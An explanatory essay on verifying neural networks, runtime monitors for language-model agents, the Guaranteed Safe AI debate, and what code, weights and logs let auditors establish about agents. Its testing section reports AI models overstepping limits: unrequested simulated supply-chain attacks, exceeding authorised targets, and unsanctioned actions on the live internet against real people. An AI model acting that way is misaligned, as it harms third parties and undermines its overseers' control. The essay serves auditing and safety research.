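A worst-case guarantee is obvious for one line of code, but a verifier has to calculate it for a neural network. The simplest method replaces each input with its lowest and highest possible values, then works out the lowest and highest values each unit could take.

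Suppose a small network controls the heating using two thermometers, and x₁ and x₂ are their readings in degrees above 20. The network computes:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − 1.2h₂

It switches the heating on if y is negative. If neither thermometer is ever wrong by more than half a degree, the bounds are:

| | Room at 23 degrees | Room at 21 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 2.5 to 3.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
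| h₁ | 5 to 7 | 1 to 3 |
| h₂ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| y | 3.8 to 7 | −0.2 to 3 |

At 23 degrees y is always positive, so the heating stays off whatever the two errors are. At 21 degrees the lower bound on y is −0.2, but the true minimum is 0.8, so no pair of readings makes y negative. The bound is too low because it combines the smallest h₁, which requires both readings to be 0.5, with the largest h₂, which requires x₁ to be 1.5.

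The verifier can fix this by splitting the range. If x₁ is between 0.5 and 1, y is at least 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If x₁ is between 1 and 1.5, y is at least 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3. Together the two cases prove that the heating stays off at 21 degrees. *Branch and bound* repeats this splitting until it has proved the property for every piece or found a real failure in one of them. The number of pieces can grow exponentially, as expected for a problem that is NP-hard in general. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that methods of this kind "can make stupid mistakes" when their bounds are loose, but that they work well in practice.

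### How far network verifiers reach

The best current evidence comes from an annual competition, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94 per cent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines branch and bound with tighter bounds than plain intervals give. The largest network in the set had 138 million parameters.

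But the ranges of allowed inputs are often tiny. In one set of problems, the task is to determine whether an image classifier gives the same answer when a camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre. Another set uses image classifiers trained specially to be provable. When every colour value in an image could change by up to 2 steps out of 255, α,β-CROWN proved that one network was right on 66 per cent of test images. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, the figure was 35 per cent.

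None of the problems the report describes involves a language model writing text. The closest is a set of problems about chatbot safety, in which a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters sorts the sentences into two classes. The proofs cover only the classifier.

Verifiers can also have bugs. The organisers recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the tool in fourth place and one from the winner. They eventually want every tool to produce proofs that another program can check. Many tools also treat arithmetic as exact, but real networks round their sums, so a proof may not hold for an input very close to a decision boundary.

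### From one decision to a whole run

A worst-case guarantee for one decision can cover a run of any length if the agent can never leave some set of safe states. Suppose the room warms by at most 0.2 degrees a minute with the heating on and cools by at most 0.1 with it off. If the sensor's error is at most half a degree, the one-line controller always keeps the heating off above 20.5 degrees and on below 19.5. A room that starts between 19.4 and 20.7 degrees therefore always stays in that range.

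The competition included problems like this for neural networks, covering nine control tasks. The tools must prove that a proposed set of states is safe and that the system never leaves it. But the state in these tasks consists of only two to six numbers, and the verifier needs an exact description of how each action changes it.

### The chance of reaching a bad state

If errors of any size are possible, a long enough series of them will take the room out of its safe band, so it is more useful to ask how likely this is within a given time. *Probabilistic model checking* calculates this likelihood by dividing the world into a finite number of states and working out the probability of moving from each state to every other.

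When the agent can still choose between actions, this model is a Markov decision process. Gross et al. (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, explain that fixing the agent's policy turns it into a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the present state and chance. If the agent has no memory or internal randomness and its actions have certain effects, the transition probabilities are:

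P(s → s′) = Σ P(o | s), summed over every o that makes the agent move from s to s′

If the agent has a memory, each state must also include the memory's contents.

Suppose a robot drives along a path beside a ditch. It can be in the centre of the path, at the edge or in the ditch, and it can't get out of the ditch. In the centre, its camera misreads its position 10 per cent of the time, and each misreading sends the robot to the edge. At the edge, the camera misreads its position 20 per cent of the time, and each misreading sends the robot into the ditch. Otherwise the robot returns to the centre.

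| From | To centre | To edge | To ditch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Edge | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Ditch | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let c be the probability of ever reaching the ditch from the centre, and e the probability from the edge. Each must equal the average of the probabilities one step later:

c = 0.9c + 0.1e

e = 0.8c + 0.2

The only solution is c = e = 1, so a robot that drives forever is certain to end up in the ditch. Starting from the centre, this takes 55 steps on average. To find the probability that the robot ends up in the ditch within a fixed number of steps, the model checker sets c and e to zero and applies the two equations once for each step. The probability is 2 per cent for two steps, 16 per cent for ten and 84 per cent for a hundred.

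Now suppose the robot has a destination, and at each step from the centre it has a 5 per cent chance of arriving and stopping safely. The first equation becomes c = 0.85c + 0.1e, and c falls to 2/7, or about 29 per cent. Sampling would give roughly the same answer, but the equations are exact for this model, and they work equally well when the probability is one in a billion.

### An aircraft that steers by camera

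Boeing has developed an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses an image from an onboard camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading angle. A simple controller then chooses to go straight, turn left or turn right.

Because nobody can list the probabilities of all possible camera images, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced the camera and the network, TaxiNet, with a table of error rates. They divided positions into five bands and headings into three, then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known answers. The aircraft pointed straight ahead in 7,035 of these. TaxiNet classified 4,748 of them correctly, 2,139 as a left heading and 148 as a right heading, which gives probabilities of 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021.

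Together, these tables, the controller and a simple model of the aircraft's movement formed a Markov chain. The model checker PRISM then calculated the probability that the aircraft would move more than 8 metres from the centreline or turn more than 35 degrees away from it. For a run of up to 30 steps, this took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop. The size of the network doesn't affect the calculation, because the chain represents the network only by its error rates.

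An aircraft on the centreline and pointing straight ahead should go straight, but according to the tables it does so only 61 per cent of the time and turns right 27 per cent of the time. After turning right, it has a 3.7 per cent chance of turning right again, which in this coarse model counts as exceeding the 35-degree limit. The probability of exceeding the limit within two commands is therefore about 1 per cent.

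Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a check that rejects images on which the network's internal activity suggests a mistake. About 82 per cent of images passed, and the network read the heading correctly on 76 per cent of those, compared with 70 per cent of all images. The check made both kinds of failure less likely. If it rejects an image, the system takes another, and the system gives up after ten rejections in a row. In the model, the chance of this is 0.179¹⁰, or about one in 30 million per reading. I don't believe that figure, because ten images of the same taxiway in the same light are likely to be rejected together.

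PRISM's results are exact for the chain, but they apply to a real aircraft only under several assumptions. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that the distribution of images must stay fixed and that the test images must be independent draws from it. To keep the model simple, they also treat errors in position and heading as independent of each other. In the chain, each misreading is also independent of the last, given the aircraft's true position.

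The robot by the ditch shows how much this last assumption can matter. Someone who measures the camera's error rate by repeatedly placing the robot at the edge may get 20 per cent. In use, however, the robot gets to the edge only when its camera has just misread something, perhaps because the lens is dirty. If the chance of a second misreading is then 60 per cent, the robot reaches the ditch after 18 steps on average instead of 55.

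Later work addressed the assumption of a fixed distribution. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, found that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91 per cent of bright images but only 54 per cent of dark ones, so a single table for both would be wrong in either. They built a separate chain for each lighting condition and showed how to calculate an upper limit on the probability of failure for any sequence of bright and dark stretches. An expert still has to list the conditions in advance and supply images of each.

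*SAVER* (2024), a toolbox for checking networks by sampling, does not use the table of error rates. In its TaxiNet test, random noise corrupts every pixel, and the aircraft starts 5 metres off the centreline with a heading error of 10 degrees. The aircraft was required to be back within 1 metre of the centreline after 100 metres of taxiing with a probability of 90 per cent, and it did not meet this requirement. The test needed 381 samples, the number Hoeffding's formula gives for an error of 0.1 with 99.9 per cent confidence.

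### Language-model agents as Markov chains

An agent built on a language model also moves between states at random, so model checking can apply to it in principle. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a state might contain the agent's progress on its task, its memory and the tools it has used, with labels for facts such as whether it has exceeded its budget.

What can be proved about an agent depends on its memory. *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats an agent as an ordinary control program in which a language model chooses among the permitted actions. If the agent's memory has a fixed size, methods for finite systems apply. If it can only start subtasks and return from them in order, methods for a slightly larger class of systems apply. If it can read and write unlimited memory, some questions about it have no general solution,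 as with Rice's theorem.

The simplest case is an agent with no memory in a world whose rules are known. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a tool for checking such agents. The user supplies a Markov decision process, and the language model proposes an action for each state. The tool can then check, for example, whether the agent runs out of fuel or crashes.

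Most real agents work in places where nobody knows the transition probabilities. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) estimates them from recordings of earlier runs. An expert chooses a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, and each combination of answers is a state. The program counts how often one state follows another. In one household example, the recordings contained 184 transitions from the state where the agent was in the kitchen and the stove was off. The stove came on in 31 of them, so the estimated probability is 16.8 per cent. While the agent is running, a monitor uses these probabilities to calculate the risk of reaching an unsafe state and intervenes if the risk exceeds a threshold.

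The table gives results for a simulated household agent. AgentSpec is an earlier monitor that follows fixed rules and makes no predictions.

| Monitor | Runs that became unsafe | Runs that completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| AgentSpec | 19.8% | 59.4% |
| ProbGuard, asks the agent to reconsider at 10% risk | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| ProbGuard, stops the agent at 10% risk | 2.6% | 10.4% |
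| ProbGuard, stops the agent at 50% risk | 21.4% | 41.1% |

Prediction made the agent safer than fixed rules did only at the stricter settings, where the agent also completed fewer tasks. When stopped at a predicted risk of 50 per cent, the agent was less safe and completed fewer tasks than it did with AgentSpec.

In simulated driving, ProbGuard warned of some violations up to 38.7 seconds ahead. Its probability estimates look much less reliable. In one scenario, the chain put the chance of a collision at 47 per cent when the car was almost stationary with no pedestrian or priority vehicle ahead, and at 57 per cent when it was moving with a priority vehicle ahead. The test scenarios were already known to produce violations, so these figures are weak evidence about ordinary driving.

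### Do past runs support a guarantee?

With enough recorded transitions, the probability calculated from the learnt chain is guaranteed, at a chosen level of confidence, to be within a chosen error of the true one. In an example from Wang and colleagues with ten states, an error of 0.05 and 99 per cent confidence, one state has 400 recorded transitions but would need about 1,090. An error of 0.05 may be good enough for deciding when to interrupt a household robot, but it is far too large to show that a failure happens less than once in a million runs.

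A transition that never occurs in the data may still be possible. The network did not output a right heading for any of the 2,101 images of TaxiNet's aircraft heading left, so Păsăreanu and colleagues' chain gives that mistake a probability of zero. By the 3/n rule, it could still happen as often as once in about 700 images. They calculated confidence intervals to allow for errors in the table, but left out the transitions they had never observed, and the calculation was too slow for runs longer than four steps. ProbGuard instead gives a small probability to every unobserved transition that an expert considers possible. This is safer than using zero, but the size of that probability is chosen rather than measured.

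More data doesn't fix a model whose states leave out something that matters. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A chain whose state records only "stove on, agent outside" gives the same risk of breaking this rule after one minute outside as after nine. The statistical guarantee doesn't cover this error, because it assumes that the true system is a Markov chain over the chosen states.

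The guarantee also requires the agent to keep behaving as it did in the recordings. A new version of the language model, a different kind of user, or a prompt from the monitor to reconsider can change the transition probabilities. The guarantee is therefore weaker than a proof from the source code, which would cover inputs that nobody has recorded.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by Dalrymple and others, proposes such guarantees as a general approach to AI safety. The approach has three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in the world model. In the TaxiNet study, the world model was the Markov chain, the specification was the limits of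 8 metres and 35 degrees, and the verifier was PRISM.

The paper argues that critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards, and that AI systems may soon be at least as critical. It proposes requiring developers to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in the safety of systems above some level of risk or capability. For rare failures, such evidence is hard to get from ordinary testing, whereas a proof can cover situations that were never tested.

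The main objection is that a proof is only as reliable as its model of the world and the sensors. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by some of the approach's defenders, calls Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds the two most substantial critiques. Dickson wrote that advocates mostly expect proofs that can effectively guarantee a zero failure rate for complex systems in the physical world. Agustin_Martinez_Suñe answered that this misdescribes the proposal, because the specification can set a limit on the probability of harm.

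Proving a limit on the probability of failure avoids promising perfection, but the limit still depends on the noise model, and small errors in that model matter most when the limit is very low.

A better reply is that the world model doesn't have to be exact. It can be cautious and include everything that might happen, just as interval bounds include some values that never occur. It is hard to include everything without making the model so broad that it proves nothing. One critic, in the comments on the defenders' reply, calls the claim that this is feasible "risible". The comments also include the question of how anyone could make such a model of human psychology, which would be necessary for a system that might manipulate its users.

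I think the critics are right about systems that deal mainly with people. Even for an aircraft on a taxiway, described by only five positions and three headings, the first model left out the difference between light and dark. The case for proof is much stronger where engineers have built the surroundings. Another commenter, who shares many of the critics' doubts, thinks improving software security is one part of the plan worth saving.

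Monitoring a system while it runs is useful even when there is a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the world model and a monitor can check whether the model still fits. The first critic is therefore also wrong to argue that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) includes a similar check, made offline before the system is used. It proves a safety guarantee from a model of the camera's errors, then tests whether the guarantee holds in a new setting. If it doesn't, someone has to collect new data or restrict where the system can operate.

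Defenders also expect AI to greatly reduce the work that formal proofs take, and there is now some evidence for this. Two people at Stony Brook University used the AI coding tool Claude Code to build a verifier, Vibecheck, in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition, settling 3,108 of the 3,373 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. Verifiers that are easier to build will help where the world model is already good. They wouldn't have revealed TaxiNet's trouble with dark images, which was discovered only because someone tested it on such images.

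## What does access to code and weights tell an auditor of a language-model agent?

Current verifiers can't handle a language model that writes text, so nobody can yet prove what an agent built on one will do. An outside auditor has to work from the agent's code and weights, test runs, and whatever records its operator kept. The auditor may want to predict how the agent will treat next month's customers, or to explain why it refused one customer a refund last Tuesday. Code and weights are much more useful for explaining the refusal than for predicting next month's behaviour, provided the operator kept the right records.

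### What determines the agent's action

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, follow a customer-support agent through a refund dispute. In their simplified version, the model gives a score, z, to each of four possible next steps, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T), summed over every step j

T is the *temperature*, a setting in the surrounding program. A higher temperature makes unlikely steps more probable. In practice, "temperature zero" means greedy decoding.

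| Next step | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| Pass the case to a person | 1.35 | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Ask the customer a question | 1.0 | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| Refuse the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

The program then draws a pseudorandom number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, the agent looks up the order if the number is below 0.637 and passes the case to a person if it is between 0.637 and 0.839. Before the draw, an auditor with the weights, the settings and the exact prompt can calculate that the agent has a 20 per cent chance of passing the case to a person. If the auditor also has a record that the number drawn was 0.70, they can be certain that the agent passed the case to a person.

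This choice affects the agent's later steps, because looking up the order adds new data to the next prompt, while asking a question adds the customer's reply. Hydari and Iqbal sort the sources of variation by where they enter the agent. The table adapts their list for auditors.

| What affects the action | Fixing it in advance | Reproducing it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Possible for whoever holds them, but the supplier of a hosted model can replace them | Possible if someone kept that version |
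| Surrounding program, including retries and safety checks | Mostly possible, though retries and timeouts depend on timing | Possible with the same version, stored data and timing |
| Prompt, including memory and retrieved documents | Possible in a test, not with real users | Possible if the operator logged the full text |
| Random choice of tokens | Possible with a seed or at temperature zero | Possible with the generator's state |
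| Numerical effects of the hardware | Partly possible on one's own machines, rarely on a hosted service | Difficult, because they depend on what else the server was doing |
| Tool outputs and live data | Possible in a test that uses frozen copies | Possible if the operator recorded every reply |

In live use, an operator can fix the weights, most of the surrounding program and, by setting a seed, the random choice of tokens. But as Hydari and Iqbal point out, a fixed seed doesn't stop a web page from changing. An auditor can describe anything the operator can't fix only with probabilities, no matter how much of the code is open.

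### The same question a thousand times

Temperature zero removes the random draw, so a language model should give the same answer to the same prompt every time. In September 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, showed that this often isn't true. The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time.

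The model's 1,000 answers came in 80 different versions. The most common version appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random would match less than 8 per cent of the time. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. They diverged at the 103rd token, where 992 said that he was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

Thinking Machines Lab found that the variation in a language model's output came from other people's requests. A server processes several requests together as a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. Different batch sizes make the graphics chip add the same numbers in a different order. The lab ruled out a common explanation, that the many parts of the chip finish their work in an unpredictable order, because repeating the same calculation on the same chip gave exactly the same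 result every time.

The order of the additions matters because the chip rounds after each step. If it kept only three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 would come to 1,000, because each 4 would be lost in rounding, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) would come to 1,010. Yuan and colleagues, whose experiments also involved rounding, changed the batch size deliberately, whereas on a public server it changes with traffic.

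The same set of requests to the server always produces the same answers, so nothing is random to someone who can see all of them. But a single user, or an auditor with only that user's records, can't see the other requests, which also affect the answer, so knowing the exact weights and prompt isn't enough to reproduce it.

The remedy is to make the chip add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers were identical. The server was slower, however, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to handle 1,000 requests on a smaller model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same remedy in SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, with an average slowdown of 34 per cent. SGLang also lets users set a seed for each request, which makes answers repeatable above temperature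 zero. A different chip or software version can still change the result, so an auditor also needs to know which ones were used.

Running a model on one's own machine sometimes makes its outputs repeatable. *Causal Agent Replay* describes a local model that produced identical outputs across runs when it handled one request at a time with a fixed seed. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether agents discriminate, reports that another locally served model returned different actions for identical requests, even at temperature zero. Batching may explain the difference, because a local server can also process many requests at once.

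### Repeated successes and failures

Differences in wording matter little if the agent still does the job, but often the result changes too. This happened when Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents repeatedly on the same tasks.

*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) measures something similar for a model that writes programs describing simple game worlds. The researchers repeatedly sent a hosted model the same request with the same seed. The program was exactly right on 34 to 40 per cent of calls for three of the games, and almost never for two others. For Minesweeper, it was right on none of 50 calls at any level of difficulty.

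If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, two attempts end the same way with probability:

p² + (1 − p)²

At success rates of 34 to 40 per cent, two attempts give the same result 52 to 55 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than two coin tosses match. On Minesweeper the model failed every time, so its results were very consistent. An auditor who gives a reliability figure for an agent therefore needs to say which tasks it covers. Fifty failures also don't show that success is impossible, since by the 3/n rule the model could still succeed on up to about 6 per cent of calls.

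Safety testers also report behaviour as rates. In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model. In simulations, Astra carried out unrequested attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) gives the rates as 29.2 per cent of runs for Astra and 6.3 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra without OpenAI's filters for cyber misuse.

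OpenAI's own test ranks the two models in the opposite order. According to the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, when the models faced a difficult or impossible task without production safeguards, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall.

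Both sets of results could be right, because the two tests put the models in different situations. Neither figure can be used to forecast how often Astra will overstep in a particular company, though AISI's is good evidence that the behaviour is possible.

A rate can also cover several models at once. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026) reports that AISI ran a challenge 122 times in July. In ten of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The resulting rate of about 8 per cent isn't the rate for any one model, because Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the ten and Sol for the others.

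### Reproducing a past decision

If the operator recorded the agent's observations and random numbers during one of those ten runs, an investigator can predict the agent's actions in that run under shared noise, instead of estimating how probable they were.

An auditor with the code and weights can try to reproduce a recorded run by running the model again on the same prompts. This requires the same software and random numbers, and a server that rounds in the same way. A recorded seed may not be enough, because the next random number also depends on how many the program has already drawn. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) addresses this problem in a study of 147 archived runs, 71 of which failed, from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The study runs the recorded code in a fresh copy of the apps and stops at the first output that differs from the record. One version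 uses the archive's stated settings, including the seed, and another resets the random number generator before every interaction. The second version makes the conditions uniform, but it doesn't show how the original program handled its generator.

The other way is to play back the model's recorded replies without running the model. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) stores each reply from the model or a tool, along with a hash of the request that led to it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. When the surrounding program makes the same request during a replay, it gets the stored reply. This rebuilds the same run as long as the program depends on nothing outside the log. A strict mode checks for outside dependencies, and would catch a program that reads the computer's clock.

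Playback shows that the logged replies led the surrounding program to take these actions, but not that the weights produced those replies. If an operator had typed a false reply into the log, playback would still work. An auditor with the weights could run the model and compare its replies with the log, but a mismatch wouldn't prove forgery, since an honest server can give 80 different answers to one prompt. The auditor would learn more by calculating how probable each recorded token is under the weights, then seeking an explanation for any token the model would almost never choose.

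*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) combines playback with new runs to find which step caused a failure. The system rebuilds the agent's exact situation at one step, changes something, and lets the agent continue. An auditor could test, for example, whether the refund agent would still have refused if the order database had replied correctly. After the change, the agent may make requests that aren't in the log, so the answer is a probability again. The system can't guarantee an exact match for hosted models, so it reports how often a repeated call leads to the same action.

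None of this works if the operator keeps only the agent's final answer. Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging the full prompt, the model's output, the action the program read from it, the tool's reply, and every retry, safety check and memory update. That can mean storing a lot of personal data. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a hazard-analysis tool that by default stores only hashes of its prompts and replies. Anyone who still has the text can use its hash to prove that it is unaltered, but an auditor who has only the hashes can't recover the text or replay the run.

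Good records can make even a long run repeatable. *FM-Bench* (2026) tests language models as managers in a simulation that can last 20 simulated years, and every published result can be reproduced exactly from its log. The seed for each scored world comes from a secret number combined with a public one. The organisers release the seed after the round closes, so contestants can't predict the world but anyone can check it later.

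### Proving which program made the decision

Similarly, a government agency that uses an algorithm to make decisions about people may need to keep the algorithm secret while making them, yet show afterwards that it followed its own rules. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to do this for decisions such as issuing visas or selecting taxpayers for an audit. The paper argued that publishing the source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient.

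Reading code doesn't always reveal what it will do, as Rice's theorem implies. Even when the code is simple, reading it doesn't show whether it was used properly. "Accountable Algorithms" gives the example of the American visa lottery. Suppose the government published a fair program for picking the winners. An official could still run a different program, leave out some applicants, or run the fair program repeatedly until a friend won, and nobody could detect this from the code. Disclosing the code can also do harm, by exposing private information or showing tax cheats how to avoid an audit.

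Their alternative uses cryptography, and for a lottery it would work roughly like this:

1. Before the draw, the agency publishes a *commitment* to its program and its list of applicants. A commitment is like a sealed envelope. It reveals nothing about its contents, but the agency can't change them without being caught.
2. The agency also commits to a secret random number. It later combines this with a public number that it couldn't have known or controlled, and the result becomes the seed.
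3. With the winners, the agency publishes a *zero-knowledge proof*. This proves that the committed program, run on the committed list and seed, picked those winners, without revealing the program or the list.
4. If there is a dispute, a court can order the agency to open the commitments and can check the contents itself.

Kroll and colleagues call their aim procedural regularity, which means that the agency fixed one rule in advance and applied it to everyone. In terms of a = f(o, m, r), the agency proves that a past action followed from a program, inputs and random numbers, and that it didn't pick these to get the result it wanted. The proof can't be used to predict the next lottery, because that lottery's seed doesn't exist yet.

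Proof that an agency ran the program it committed to doesn't show that the program's rule was a good one. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, argued that the causes of bias often lie in broader social processes rather than in the code, so technical tools can't guarantee results free of discrimination. An agency could run its program exactly as promised and still treat people unfairly because of the data it used.

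The scheme is harder to apply to language models. Committing to a file of weights is easy, but proving a calculation in zero knowledge takes far more computing than running it. The proof also has to specify the calculation exactly, including how it rounds, and an ordinary server's rounding changes with its traffic. Committing to the weights and logs without the proof would take less computing, and would at least stop an operator from quietly changing either one after a complaint.

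### How much access does an auditor need?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the network's internal activity and the ability to train the model further. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how developers built and deployed the system, such as training data, internal test results and source code in the ordinary sense. As far as the public knew at the start of 2024, outside auditors of leading commercial models had mostly had black-box access.

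Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for an audit. An AI system has so many possible inputs that a black-box auditor must guess which ones matter, and may miss a failure with an unusual trigger. The auditor also can't test a safety filter separately from the model behind it. And a developer who knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

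An auditor with the weights can search better for inputs that make the model fail, by calculating how each small change to an input would affect the output and following the changes that lead towards a failure. Training the model further can reveal dangerous abilities that it has but doesn't normally show. Developers worry that auditors might leak the weights, so Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any procedure they like on a system without being able to copy it.

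*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) instead proposes black-box access as a minimum. It argues that queries provide concrete evidence about the actual system, which documents may not, and that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That guarantee holds only for the same version of the system and for inputs like those tested. OpenAI's and AISI's results for Astra show how much behaviour can depend on the inputs. The two papers are compatible, because black-box access can be useful as a minimum without being sufficient.

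An auditor who can only watch an agent is worse off than one who can query it. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what such an observer can infer about the agent's choices in a new situation. They assume that the agent has an internal model of the world that correctly predicts the effects of the agent's actions in the situation already observed, and that the agent always picks the action with the best expected result.

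In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Patients are of five equally common kinds, two of which naturally have good blood pressure. The observer knows how often patients with good and poor blood pressure recover on each treatment. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients on a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. The table shows two models of the world that the AI might have learnt. Both match the existing records exactly.

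| Patients | Recover on A | Recover on B | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing patients, in both models | 40% | 60% | B |
| Everyone on the second drug, Model 1 | 20% | 80% | B |
| Everyone on the second drug, Model 2 | 80% | 40% | A |

The models differ only about the three kinds of patient whose blood pressure used to be poor. No records show how these patients respond to either treatment once the drug has improved their blood pressure. In Model 1, A cures none of the three kinds and B cures two. In Model 2, A cures all three and B cures none. The observer can't tell which model the AI has learnt, so it can't predict the AI's choice.

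Bellot and colleagues give the exact condition under which past behaviour does settle the matter. In this example, the observer can rule out treatment A only if:

P(good pressure and recovery, on B) + P(good pressure and no recovery, on A) > 1

Here the sum is 0.4 + 0.2. Only 40 per cent of existing patients have good blood pressure, so neither term can exceed 0.4, and the condition would fail whatever the treatments did. The observer can work out the choice from past behaviour only if the new condition was already common. If the observer knows that something about blood pressure will change but not what, they cannot rule out any choice.

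An observer cannot answer some questions about an AI from its behaviour, even when the questions don't involve a new situation. One example is whether the AI expects that a patient would do equally well if the patient belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any behaviour is consistent with the answer "yes".

These assumptions make the observer's task easier. If the AI's model may be slightly wrong about the old situation, or the AI may be pursuing a goal that only resembles recovery, the observer can rule out even fewer of the AI's possible choices.

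Access to the code removes much of this uncertainty. An auditor who can run the medical AI can give it the records of a patient on the second drug and see what it chooses, without having to infer its model of the world. Black-box access would be enough for that. But the auditor first has to think of the second drug and describe the new patients realistically. Casper and colleagues' argument applies here, because the weights can help an auditor search for troublesome inputs that nobody had thought of, although they don't show how often those inputs will occur.

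### What the EU AI Act lets authorities demand

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has separate rules for data, code and logs. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, Article 74 gives national authorities full access to the provider's documentation and to the data sets used for training, validation and testing. They can get the source code only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements and other tests and checks have not settled the question. Google had lobbied the EU in 2021, claiming that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated, but the Act does treat code as a last resort.

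Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, such as the language model inside an agent. The Commission can do this if the provider's information isn't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU. It can then request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

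Neither article specifically covers logs of real use, but other articles do for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations that use the systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 21 lets authorities demand the logs that the provider controls.

These logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, which takes less detail than replaying a run exactly. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, the Act specifically requires a record of input data, but only for inputs that led to a match. The provider of an agent that screens job applicants could probably comply without recording its random seeds or every reply from its tools. An authority with the agent's code and logs might therefore still be unable to reproduce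 a decision that an applicant complained about.
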